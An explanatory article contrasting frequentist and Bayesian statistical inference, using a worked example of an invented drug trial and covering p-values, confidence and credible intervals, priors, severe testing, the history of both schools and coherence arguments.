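# Frequentist and Bayesian Inference in Scientific Practice: Where They Differ and What the Difference Changes

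## One trial analysed both ways

Frequentist and Bayesian statistics are the two main approaches to statistical inference, which is drawing conclusions about an unknown quantity from data partly shaped by chance. A frequentist judges a method by how often it would lead researchers into error if they used it repeatedly. A Bayesian calculates how probable different values of the quantity are, given the data and a starting distribution of belief. Both use the same mathematics of probability and often get nearly the same numbers from the same data, but they disagree about what kinds of things can have a probability. This disagreement affects practical decisions, such as when researchers may stop a clinical trial and how much a surprising result should change their beliefs.

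In an invented trial, doctors randomly assign 400 patients with a dangerous illness to standard care or a new drug, 200 to each. On standard care 60 patients die (30%), and on the new drug 44 die (22%). The observed risk difference is −8 percentage points, where a minus sign means fewer deaths on the drug. The true risk difference, which nobody observes, is the one the trial would find if it could enrol an unlimited number of such patients. Statisticians call an unknown quantity like this a parameter and often write it as θ (theta).

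### The frequentist analysis

A frequentist starts by asking how far the estimate might stray from θ by luck. Imagine the doctors running the same trial many times, with θ the same each time. The number of deaths in each arm would vary, and so would the estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of those imagined estimates, and the usual formula for a difference between two proportions gives

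SE = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) = 0.0437, or 4.37 points.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, objected to using this formula to test whether two rates are equal, because it estimates the two rates separately. They preferred to pool the arms. Here that gives 104 deaths among 400 patients and a standard error of 4.39 percentage points, so the choice does not change this trial's conclusions.

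Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives z = −8 / 4.37 = −1.83. The null hypothesis, the hypothesis under test, is that the drug has no effect on the death rate (θ = 0). If it were true, z would approximately follow the standard normal curve, and 6.7% of trials would give a value at least 1.83 away from zero in either direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.067. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

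Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the p-value calculation assumes the whole statistical model, not only the null hypothesis. The model includes assumptions about how the study was conducted, such as that the randomisation worked and that nobody chose this comparison for publication because it looked good. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions, including the null hypothesis, held, but it does not identify which one is false.

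As Greenland and colleagues point out, the calculation behind the 6.7% assumes that chance alone produced the difference, so it cannot also give the probability that this assumption is true, though people often describe the figure that way. The 6.7% is also not the probability that the drug is useless.

By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, and this trial's p-value is above that. With 42 deaths on the drug instead of 44, p would have been 0.038, and the result would have been significant. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar recall the statistician George Cobb pointing out that the convention is circular, since many colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and many people use it because they were taught it in college. One of the six principles in the American Statistical Association's statement,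 listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), is that scientific conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

Missing the threshold does not show that the drug fails, because zero is only one of many values of θ compatible with the data. The hypothesis that the drug prevents 16 deaths per 100 patients, twice what the trial observed, is as far from the estimate as zero is, and with the same standard error its p-value is also 0.067.

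If we test every possible value of θ in this way, the values with p above 0.05 form the 95% confidence interval. It runs from −16.6 to +0.6 points, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% describes the method. If researchers keep computing such intervals in valid applications, 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. This particular interval either contains θ or does not, and frequentist theory assigns no probability to either possibility. In simulations, only about 83% of repeat trials, rather than 95%, produce an estimate inside the first trial's interval, because the first estimate is itself off-centre by some unknown amount.

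The doctors can also use the same arithmetic to make decisions. Suppose they decide in advance to declare an effect whenever z falls beyond ±1.96. The rule's Type I error rate, how often they would declare an effect when there is none, is 5%. Its power is how often they would detect a real effect of a stated size. If the drug really did cut the death rate from 30% to 22%, a trial of this size would reach significance only about 45% of the time. The invented trial was therefore too small to detect such an effect reliably, and a result just short of significance is about what one would expect even if the drug works well.

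Trained people often get these definitions wrong. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians. In one study, 80% of methodology instructors and every psychology student accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant result. In another, only about 2% of Dutch students and researchers rejected all six false statements about a confidence interval. Lytsy and colleagues also found some badly worded questions and a few with a wrong answer marked as right, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the errors recur across countries and decades. People tend to read the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true, and the confidence interval as a range that probably holds the true value. Finding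 either probability requires a Bayesian calculation.

### The Bayesian analysis

Bayes' theorem is a rule for turning a conditional probability around. Write y for the data, and read the upright bar as "given":

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

On the right, p(θ) is the prior, the probability distribution the analyst gives θ before using the new data, and p(y | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data viewed as a function of θ. The left side is the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. The term p(y) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and here it only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

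The likelihood measures how well each value of θ predicts the observed result. It is not the probability of θ, despite the word's everyday meaning. In the invented trial, an estimate of −8 is about five times as probable if the true difference is −8 as if it is zero. Calculating the probability of either value with Bayes' theorem also requires the prior.

Few real problems have a solution short enough to do by hand, but this one does. Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation*, notes that an analyst can take the estimate and standard error from an ordinary statistical package and treat them as a normal likelihood, a bell curve over θ. He does this for odds ratios and hazard ratios on a logarithmic scale, and it works equally well for a risk difference in a trial of this size. If the prior is also a bell curve, so is the posterior. The rule for combining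 them is simplest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation or standard error):

posterior precision = prior precision + data precision

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × estimate) / posterior precision

The posterior mean is thus an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with more weight on the more precise of the two. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) goes through the algebra. The height of a bell curve is *e* raised to a negative quadratic in θ. Multiplying two such curves adds their exponents, and the sum of two quadratics is another quadratic, so the product is also a bell curve. The coefficient of θ² in each exponent is proportional to that curve's precision, so adding the exponents adds the precisions.

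The analyst now has to pick a prior. A flat prior favours no value of θ over another on the chosen scale, so its precision is zero and the posterior's mean and standard deviation come entirely from the data. The posterior is a normal curve with mean −8 and standard deviation 4.37. Under this prior, the probability that the drug reduces deaths is 96.6%, the share of the curve's area that lies below zero. (The remaining 3.4% is half the p-value, apart from rounding, because the normal curve is symmetric.) A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from −16.6 to +0.6. The endpoints are the same as before, but only a Bayesian can say that θ lies between them with 95% probability.

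A flat prior treats a drug that prevents 20 deaths per 100 patients as no less plausible than one that prevents a single death, which few doctors believe. Spiegelhalter describes a sceptical prior as having a mean of zero and a spread that expresses doubt about large effects. If its standard deviation is 4 percentage points, the prior gives 95% probability to a true difference between about −8 and +8 points, and about 2% to a reduction of 8 points or more.

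The prior precision is 1/4² = 0.0625 and the data precision is 1/4.37² = 0.0524, which add up to a posterior precision of 0.1149. The posterior mean is 0.0524 × (−8) / 0.1149 = −3.6 points, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√0.1149, or 2.95 points. The probability that the drug reduces deaths is now 89%.

| Analysis | Estimate (points) | 95% interval (points) | Probability that the drug reduces deaths |
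|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | −8.0 | −16.6 to +0.6 (confidence) | none assigned |
| Bayesian, flat prior | −8.0 | −16.6 to +0.6 (credible) | 96.6% |
| Bayesian, sceptical prior | −3.6 | −9.4 to +2.1 (credible) | 89% |

The sceptical prior more than halves the estimated benefit. It has the same effect as an earlier trial of nearly 480 patients that found no difference, so it carries slightly more weight than the actual trial's data. Whether that much doubt is reasonable depends on the justification for the prior. The prior's influence weakens as data accumulate. If the trial had enrolled 4,000 patients with the same death rates, the posterior mean under the sceptical prior would have been −7.1.

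In the table, "reduces deaths" includes reductions too small to matter. The same posteriors also give the probability that the drug prevents at least 2 deaths per 100 patients, which is 92% under the flat prior and 71% under the sceptical one.

### What the probabilities are about

*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) compares the two schools using a plane, with possible parameter values on the horizontal axis and possible data sets on the vertical axis. A frequentist fixes one parameter value and considers all the data sets it could generate, which lie on the vertical line through that value. A Bayesian fixes the observed data set and considers all the parameter values that could have generated it, which lie on the horizontal line through that data set.

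A computer can reproduce both numbers by simulation. For the p-value, it simulates a million trials with θ fixed at zero. In about 67,000 of them, the observed difference will be at least 8 points in either direction. For the sceptic's 89%, it draws a new value of θ from the sceptical prior for each trial and keeps only the trials whose result is very close to −8 points. In 89% of those trials, θ is below zero.

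So both figures are frequencies of a sort, taken over different collections of trials. The frequentist collection requires no prior, but almost all of its trials have results that nobody observed, and every one tests a useless drug. Every trial in the Bayesian collection has the observed result, but the mix of trials depends on the prior, so someone who distrusts the prior has no reason to trust the 89%. Kristensen and Parner also caution that repeating a real experiment with the truth held fixed would not produce this collection.

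### How the two schools arose

The Bayesian calculation is much older than the frequentist one. On 23 December 1763, Richard Price read to the Royal Society an essay by Thomas Bayes, who had died two years earlier. Bayes had asked what can be inferred about the chance of an event from the number of times it has happened and failed to happen. *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) restates his answer in modern notation. With a uniform prior on the chance θ, and x occurrences in n attempts, the posterior is proportional to θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ. For the standard-care arm of the invented trial, with 60 deaths in 200 patients, the posterior mean is 30.2%. Bayes could write down the probability that θ lies between two limits, but he could not calculate it exactly when both counts were large, as the 60 deaths and 140 survivors are here.

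Pierre-Simon Laplace took up the same problem in 1774, apparently without knowing of Bayes' essay, and got round the difficulty by approximating the posterior with a normal curve. The drug analysis above uses much the same approximation. According to Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, Laplace also later stated the theorem in its general form; Bayes had solved only a special case.

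For more than a century afterwards, people called the method "inverse probability" because it reasons backwards from effects to causes. Critics such as George Boole and John Venn attacked its uniform priors. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who did most to replace the method, later credited such critics with its decline. But Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, went back to the critics' writings and concluded that inverse methods stayed respectable until Fisher, and then Jerzy Neyman, eclipsed them from the 1920s. Fienberg suggests that the method lasted so long because nobody had offered a usable, systematic alternative.

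Fisher supplied one. Edwards (1997) recounts in *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?* that Fisher defined likelihood in 1921 to separate it from inverse probability. His 1925 handbook for research workers then spread the significance test. He treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis in the experiment at hand. Neyman and Egon Pearson thought the tests lacked mathematical foundations, and in supplying some they changed the purpose of testing. They wrote in 1933 that no test based on probability theory could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They offered instead "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep errors rare in the long run. Fisher fought them bitterly over this. Working scientists mostly ignored the quarrel and merged the two approaches, computing Fisher's p-value and comparing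 it with Neyman and Pearson's fixed threshold. Lytsy and colleagues hold this mixture partly responsible for the misreadings they catalogue.

Neyman set out the theory of confidence intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). Harold Jeffreys, then the most determined defender of inverse probability in Britain, communicated the paper to the Royal Society. Over the following decades, Neyman's approach became the dominant one in theoretical statistics, as Lehmann records in *Jerzy Neyman*.

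Jeffreys published his own system in *Theory of Probability* in 1939. About six people attended his lectures on it at Cambridge after the war. The wider revival dates from the 1950s and owes most to the American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage. His 1954 book drew on the Italian Bruno de Finetti's account of probability as personal belief. It used a set of axioms to show that a rational person should maximise expected utility, weighing outcomes by such probabilities. The word "Bayesian" does not appear in the book. Fienberg traces its first known use in print to Fisher, who used it disparagingly in 1950. Savage and others then adopted it for themselves, and Bayesians popularised "frequentist" as a name for non-Bayesians.

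Bayesian inference needed a practical method of computation as well as a philosophical case. Most realistic models have many unknowns and no simple formula for the posterior, so an analyst has to deal with integrals in dozens or hundreds of dimensions. In 1953, physicists at Los Alamos published an algorithm that avoids calculating such integrals directly. It takes a random walk through the possible values, accepting or rejecting each step so that in the long run the walk visits every region in proportion to its probability. It needs only the ratio of probabilities at two points, so p(y), which is hard to compute, cancels. Martin and colleagues credit a 1990 paper by Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith with showing statisticians how widely a related algorithm applied, just as desktop computers became fast and common. Limited computing power may not fully explain the delay. Tanner and Wong (2011),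 in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, argue that problems in statistical physics and ordinary statistics differed in structure, and that statisticians could use the physicists' method widely only after connecting it with their own techniques for handling unobserved variables.

Drug regulators now accept Bayesian analyses in some trials. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), deals mainly with trials whose principal conclusion is based on a posterior distribution. One of its examples is Rebyota, which the FDA approved in 2022 to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection of the gut. The main analysis of the final-stage trial used a Bayesian model to include data from an earlier placebo-controlled study of the same product.

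## The case for frequentist inference

The FDA's older practice is to require a p-value below a preset level from a test the company specified in advance. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, concede that such a rule is inflexible and its level arbitrary, but value it for being impartial and hard to manipulate. A company that believes in its drug and a regulator who doubts it get the same p-value from the same test on the same data. Whatever either believes, if the drug does nothing, a two-sided 5% test gives the company only a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the drug's favour.

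Frequentists want this kind of guarantee from a statistical method. A 95% confidence interval has the same coverage whether the true risk difference is 0, −8 or −20 points, so the doctors in the invented trial can rely on it without first agreeing on which values are plausible. As with a p-value, the guarantee holds only if the statistical model is sound, and Mayo and Cox expect good design and analysis to ensure that it is.

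Frequentists disagree about how a long-run error rate bears on a single study. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, and more recently the philosopher Deborah Mayo have given different answers.

### Fisher: the p-value as evidence

Fisher saw statistics as reasoning from particular data to general conclusions. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he described the previous fifteen years of mathematical statistics as a reconstruction of logical ideas more than mathematical ones. He argued that when a p-value is small, either "an exceptionally rare chance has occurred" or the null hypothesis is false (quoted in Sprenger, 2013, *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*). Chance becomes a less believable explanation as the p-value gets smaller.

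Fisher left the harm done by mistakes out of this calculation. He thought that nobody could honestly quantify the harm from a wrong conclusion in pure research, and that it had no bearing on the strength of the evidence anyway. On his view, the doctors in the invented trial should report p = 0.067 as modest evidence against "no effect" and leave readers to combine it with other evidence.

But rarity alone does not discredit a hypothesis. Sprenger gives the example of a fair coin tossed ten times. Every exact sequence has the same probability, 1 in 1,024, so ten heads in a row is no rarer than HTTHTTTHHH. Ten heads counts against the coin being fair because we are looking at the number of heads, and a biased coin would make such an extreme number much more likely. A significance test therefore needs at least a rough idea of what might be true if the null hypothesis is false, which Fisher left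 implicit.

### Neyman and Pearson: rules with known error rates

Neyman and Pearson made the alternative hypothesis explicit. A regulator can approve a useless drug, which is a Type I error if the null hypothesis is "no improvement", or turn away a good one, which is a Type II error. Their method is to cap the Type I error rate and then choose the rule with the greatest power. For two fully specified hypotheses, they proved that the most powerful rule is to divide the probability of the data under the alternative by their probability under the null, and reject the null when this ratio exceeds a cut-off that gives the chosen Type I error rate.

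Suppose the doctors in the invented trial plan a one-sided test for a reduction in deaths, with a Type I error rate of 5%. The best rule is to declare an effect when the observed reduction exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 7.2 points. The trial's 8-point reduction would exceed this threshold. It missed significance in the earlier analysis because the two-sided test, which allows for harm as well as benefit, requires 8.6 points. The doctors have to choose the test before seeing the data, because picking the easier one afterwards would raise the actual error rate above 5%.

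Fisher accepted such rules for industrial quality control but thought they were unsuited to scientific research, where a scientist wants to know what one set of data shows. The rules also give the same verdict, "reject", whether a result barely crosses the threshold or falls far beyond it.

Neyman was less mechanical in practice than in theory. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) collects passages from the 1950s in which he used power to interpret finished studies. He called it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it, unless the test had a high chance, such as 95%, of detecting an important departure from it. The invented trial had only about 45% power to detect an 8-point reduction, which by that standard is far too low for its two-sided result to count against such an effect.

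### Mayo: severe tests

Mayo keeps Neyman and Pearson's error probabilities but uses them to judge the individual study. In the version she developed with the economist Aris Spanos, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that fit it less well had the claim been false. Mayo and Spanos compare this to a hard exam. A high mark is good evidence that a student knows the material if someone who did not know it would almost never score so well. The mark tells the teacher about this particular student, although trusting such marks would also seldom mislead the teacher over the years.

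The one-sided test rejected "no benefit" for the invented drug. To ask whether the data support a benefit of more than 4 points, we suppose that the true benefit is exactly 4 and calculate how often a trial would then show a smaller benefit than the 8 points observed:

severity = P(observed benefit < 8, if true benefit = 4) = P(Z < (8 − 4) / 4.37) = P(Z < 0.92) = 0.82

Here Z is a standard normal variable. If the true benefit were less than 4, a result below 8 would be even more likely, so the probability of such a result is at least 0.82 if the claim is false. The same calculation works for other claims.

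| Claim about the true benefit | Severity | Probability under the sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 points | 0.97 | 89% |
| More than 2 points | 0.92 | 71% |
| More than 4 points | 0.82 | 45% |
| More than 8 points | 0.50 | 7% |
| More than 12 points | 0.18 | 0.2% |

Mayo and Spanos set no fixed threshold for severity, though they use 0.95 as an example of a high value. At that level, the trial supports only the claim that the benefit exceeds 0.8 points. A significant result does not establish an effect as large as the estimate, because if the true benefit were exactly 8 points, half of all trials would show a larger benefit and half a smaller one.

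Severity also helps readers avoid overinterpreting a nonsignificant result. Suppose a reader of the two-sided analysis concludes that the drug's benefit is at most 2 points. If the benefit were just over 2, only about 8% of trials would show a larger reduction than this one did. The claim has a severity of 0.08, so the trial gives it almost no support.

Severity also depends on sample size. A trial of 4,000 patients with death rates of 30% and 27.4% would have a p-value of 0.069, almost the same as the invented trial's. But the claim that the benefit exceeds 4 points would have a severity of only 0.16, because the larger trial can detect a much smaller effect. A confidence interval also gives a range of effects, but Mayo and Spanos object that it treats all the values inside it alike. A benefit of 16 points lies within the invented trial's 95% interval, yet the claim that the benefit exceeds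 16 points has a severity of 0.03.

In this simple case, the severities equal the posterior probabilities under a flat prior. A Bayesian might therefore say that Mayo has adopted a flat prior without admitting it. She would reply that 0.82 describes how well the trial tested the claim, and that nobody has to believe the claim to that degree. In *Severe Testing* (2019), Mayo says that seeking well-tested claims is a different goal from seeking highly probable ones, and that this difference explains much of the disagreement over statistical reform. The sceptical column shows that a claim can have a severity of 0.82 while a doubter gives it less than an even chance.

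### Why frequentists leave personal belief out of reports

For a frequentist, a probability is the share of repetitions in which something happens. Patients' outcomes vary from trial to trial, but the drug's true effect does not, so there is no series of repetitions in which it exceeds 4 points 82% of the time. The British statistician David Cox made an exception for cases where such a series exists. In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), he says that people generally agree on using Bayes' theorem if a random process with known probabilities chose the population under study.

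Sprenger's example of an HIV test shows how much a base rate can matter. The test is right 99% of the time, and 0.01% of blood donors are infected. A donor who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being infected, because false positives among the many healthy donors far outnumber true positives. A frequentist can use the 0.01% because it is an observed frequency, but most scientific hypotheses have no such base rate. Spanos argues that the example does not count against frequentist tests, because one donor's infection is an event within a statistical model, whereas those tests concern the process that generates the data.

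Frequentists also argue that readers should not inherit an author's beliefs. Fisher dismissed probabilities that express belief as "mere psychological tendencies" that were useless for science. Cox, who was milder, thought it irrational to act without considering everything relevant, including how plausible each explanation was beforehand and the consequences of a mistake. But because those judgements are subjective, he wanted to establish first what the data show. Sometimes the data settle little, and sometimes they support one conclusion so clearly that only people with strong prior opinions still doubt it. If the doctors in the invented trial published only the sceptic's estimate of 3.6 points, an enthusiast would have to remove the sceptic's prior before using the result.

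Frequentist inference also uses background knowledge. Mayo and Cox say that this knowledge usually enters through the choice of question, the design and the interpretation, without being expressed as a probability. For instance, physical theory suggests that fields from power lines carry too little energy to break molecular bonds, so a mouse experiment that finds no extra cancers means more than it would on its own.

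Critics reply that prior beliefs still influence frequentist inference through the standard of proof. In 2012 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson after seeing data more than five standard deviations from what they would expect without it. Sprenger puts the chance of such a result, if the particle did not exist, at about one in two million. The Bayesian statistician Tony O'Hagan objected that such a strict standard makes sense only if the particle was extremely improbable beforehand or a false announcement would be disastrous. Cox had accepted part of this point in 1958, writing that prior knowledge and losses enter implicitly when a test is used as a decision rule. The best frequentist defence is that these judgements affect the threshold but not the p-value, so readers can apply their own threshold to the published p-value.

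### The misreading of p-values

In 2015 the psychology journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values and confidence intervals. One of its editors, David Trafimow, had argued that significance testing is logically invalid because it draws conclusions about the probability of the null hypothesis from the p-value.

The physicist Frank Porter defends the theory in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025). He answers that the theory does not include the step that Trafimow condemns, and that the researchers who take it are the ones in error. This is a weaker defense of how researchers use the theory in practice. Porter hopes that education can reduce the confusion, but the surveys that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed found it among instructors too.

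Researchers also mistake statistical significance for importance. Sprenger borrows an example from the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak, in which diet pill A takes off 10 pounds on average and pill B takes off 3. If the standard errors are 5 pounds and 1 pound, then z is 2 for pill A and 3 for pill B, so pill B has the more significant result even though most dieters would prefer pill A.

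Frequentists can answer this objection by calculating the severity of a claim about the size of the effect. The claim that pill A takes off more than 5 pounds has a severity of 0.84, while the same claim about pill B has a severity of 0.02. The p-values concern only whether each pill has any effect, and the evidence for that is stronger for B.

Neither calculation can show why an effect occurs. Mayo and Spanos cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's complaint that researchers take a result significant at the 0.001 level as support of about 0.999 for their theory. In their own example, a test might show that the average level of lead in blood is raised, at above 12 units, but it would not identify the source of the lead.

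### Cox's two instruments

A more technical objection came from within the frequentist school. Error Statistics' *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025), an excerpt from Mayo's book posted on her blog, presents it as a joke. A frequentist tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. She gets the unreliable scale, knows it, and still says her weighing is 75% reliable, because that is the average over both outcomes of the toss.

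Cox's original version shows how the theory of best tests can lead to this mistake. A researcher wants to know whether a quantity θ is zero or positive. A fair coin toss determines whether she measures it with an imprecise instrument, with standard deviation σ₁, or a precise one, with a much smaller standard deviation σ₂. She knows which one she used. The sensible 5% test is to declare an effect if the reading exceeds 1.64 times that instrument's standard deviation.

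Now suppose she wants the greatest power to detect a true value about as large as σ₁. The precise instrument separates that value from zero almost perfectly, so she can require a reading above 5σ₂, which reduces its false alarms almost to zero with practically no loss of power. She can then let the false-alarm rate on the imprecise instrument rise to 10%, with a cut-off of 1.28σ₁, and still average 5% over both. Her overall power increases from about 63% to 69%.

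The second procedure is better by Neyman and Pearson's criterion. But if she used the imprecise instrument and got a reading of 1.4σ₁, the second procedure lets her declare an effect "at the 5% level" even though that instrument gives readings at least that high 8% of the time when there is no effect. As Cox argued, the fact that she might have used a better instrument has no bearing on the reading she has.

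Cox's remedy was to calculate error rates only over repetitions with the instrument actually used, which statisticians call conditioning. The general idea, which he took from Fisher, is to hold fixed any feature of the data that affects precision but carries no information about the unknown quantity. If the invented trial had assigned each patient by a separate coin toss, the arms might have contained 185 and 215 patients. That split gives no evidence about whether the drug works, so an analyst would use the standard error for arms of those sizes and ignore the other possible splits.

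Erich Lehmann, a leading figure in the Neyman–Pearson school, agreed that relevant conditioning should take priority over average power in scientific work. He allowed that the average might matter in some acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects samples to decide which batches of goods to accept. A frequentist can thus handle Cox's example by conditioning and still keep error rates, but must give up the idea that a good long-run average is enough.

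Conditioning also raises the question of how much to hold fixed. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts conditioning in cases like Cox's, along with another widely held principle, must accept that all the evidence from an experiment lies in its likelihood function. Error rates would then be irrelevant once the data were in, because they depend on results that did not occur. Mayo says that Birnbaum's proof is circular, though some statisticians reject her rebuttal. Whether the proof holds matters for disputes over stopping rules. Frequentists also disagree about the conditionality principle, from which Birnbaum's argument starts. Sprenger says that they usually reject it, while Mayo considers it fully justified on frequentist grounds.

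### Inference or description?

In his 2025 paper, Porter goes further than in his defence of p-values. He argues that frequentist statistics only describe measurements, and that any statement about the true value of a quantity belongs to Bayesian statistics. His main example is a search for rare particle events. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean θ + b, where b is the known average background and θ is the unknown, non-negative signal.

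Suppose the average background is 4 and the detector records nothing, which happens 1.8% of the time when there is no signal. Subtracting the background gives an estimate of −4 for the signal. The interval Porter recommends, which F. Garwood devised in 1936, puts the mean total count between 0 and 3.7 with 95% confidence. After the same subtraction, the interval for the signal runs from −4 to −0.3 and contains only physically impossible values.

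Porter would still publish the result, because it is meant to describe the measurement, and cutting it off at zero would hide that the count was unusually low. Cousins (2025), in *Comment on Frank Porter, "Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution"*, objects that the statistical model does not exist for negative signals, so the best estimate is zero. He argues that physicists should report the count and the background without calling −4 an estimate of the signal. In 1998 he and Gary Feldman proposed intervals that always contain at least one possible value of the signal. Porter complains that these intervals can be misleadingly short after a low count.

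The example has the same difficulty as Cox's instruments. Garwood's method produces intervals that contain the true value at least 95% of the time, but here the physicists know that this interval does not contain it. The method's long-run coverage is unchanged, but they can no longer use it to judge how far to trust this result.

Cousins also rejects Porter's claim that frequentists do not make inferences. He points out that statisticians have long used "inference" for frequentist methods, and that restricting the word to Bayesian ones would cause its own confusion. In *Response to Comment from Robert Cousins on Confidence intervals for the Poisson* (Porter, 2025), Porter acknowledges that his position may be more extreme than much historical precedent. He agrees that after a low count a physicist can reasonably infer that the signal is probably small, but says this "probably" expresses a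 degree of belief.

Part of this disagreement is about vocabulary. Porter cites Mayo and Cox for support because they describe p-values as evidence, which he thinks falls short of inference. But Mayo and Spanos define an inductive inference as accepting a claim that has survived a severe test, which requires no degree of belief. Under that definition, frequentists do draw conclusions about the world. Porter's objection still applies to anyone who wants to know how probable those conclusions are.

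## The case for Bayesian inference

A doctor choosing a treatment wants to know how likely the new drug is to save lives, but a p-value of 0.067 does not give that probability. Lindley (2000) starts from this point in *The philosophy of statistics*. He compares reading a p-value as the probability of the hypothesis to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a lawyer mistakes the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that the defendant is innocent. Converting one probability into the other requires Bayes' theorem, which in turn requires a prior.

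Doctors can also use a posterior to make predictions. If they start with a uniform prior on the death rate among patients who take the drug and then see 44 deaths in 200, the next such patient has a (44 + 1)/(200 + 2) = 22.3% chance of dying. Lindley likes such predictions because other people can score the forecaster once the outcome is known, as meteorologists do with forecasts of rain. If someone runs a second trial, the posterior from the first becomes the prior for the second.

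### How many significant results are false

As with the HIV test, many positive results can be false even when the error rate is low. Spiegelhalter illustrates this with a calculation he credits to a 1994 paper by Simon. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 10% work, in trials with a Type I error rate of 5% and power of 80%.

| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
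| Treatment works | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Treatment does not work | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 significant results, 45 are false, which is 36%. The tests did limit false positives to 5%, since only 45 of the 900 useless treatments passed. But a reader of medical journals sees the 125 successes and wants to know how many of them are real. If the trials had only 45% power, like the invented trial, half of the significant results would be false. If half of all tested treatments worked and the power were 80%, 6% would be false.

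A frequentist can accept this arithmetic, because it treats treatments as draws from a population with a known share of good ones. The weak point is the 10%, which nobody can observe directly, though Spiegelhalter calls it "not an unreasonable estimate". The 36% is also an average over strong and weak results. In the same set-up, about 79% of results with a p-value just under 0.05 would be false, but only about 8% of those with a p-value near 0.001, so the 36% does not apply to a result whose p-value is known.

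### Why beliefs should follow the rules of probability

Most hypotheses do not come from a population with a known base rate, so Bayesians have to explain why anyone should assign probabilities to them. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and de Finetti based their explanations on betting. They measured a person's degree of belief in a claim by the price she thinks is fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

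Suppose a much larger trial will soon settle how well the invented drug works. A doctor gives a 40% probability to a benefit of at least 4 points, 30% to a smaller benefit, and 80% to some benefit of any size. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to only 70%. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the drug has some benefit, and buys matching tickets from her on the other two claims for 40 and 30 cents, which leaves her 10 cents down. If the drug has a benefit, she collects $1 and pays out $1 on one of the two tickets she sold. If it has none, no ticket pays. She loses 10 cents either way, and bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

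The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Two mathematicians proved the converse in 1955, showing that prices that obey the rules allow no such set of bets, at least among finite collections. Bayesians call beliefs that obey the rules coherent.

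Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. The doctor has priced the same prospect at both 70 and 80 cents, and refusing to bet does not remove the contradiction. This seems a better reading than that incoherence is bad because it loses money. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out in his "Czech Book" argument that a generous bookmaker could reverse the bets and use the same prices to guarantee her a profit. The Dutch book argument still assumes that betting prices measure belief well, and it covers only the beliefs a person holds at one moment. To show that she should revise them by Bayes' theorem, Bayesians need a further argument with bets placed before and after the evidence arrives.

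The physicist Richard Cox (not the statistician David Cox) reached the same rules without mentioning bets. He published his axioms in 1946 and developed them in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961). He supposed that a number represents how plausible a claim is, and required that the plausibility of "not A" depend only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depend only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.

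The main step concerns three claims. Let F be the unknown rule for combining two plausibilities into that of a joint claim. Someone working out the plausibility of "A and B and C" can combine A with B first, or B with C first, and should get the same answer, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

If F is also smooth enough, it must be multiplication, up to a change of scale. The rule for "not A" then gives the rest of probability theory. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003) presents this as an answer to frequentists who ask why rules for frequencies should apply to anything else.

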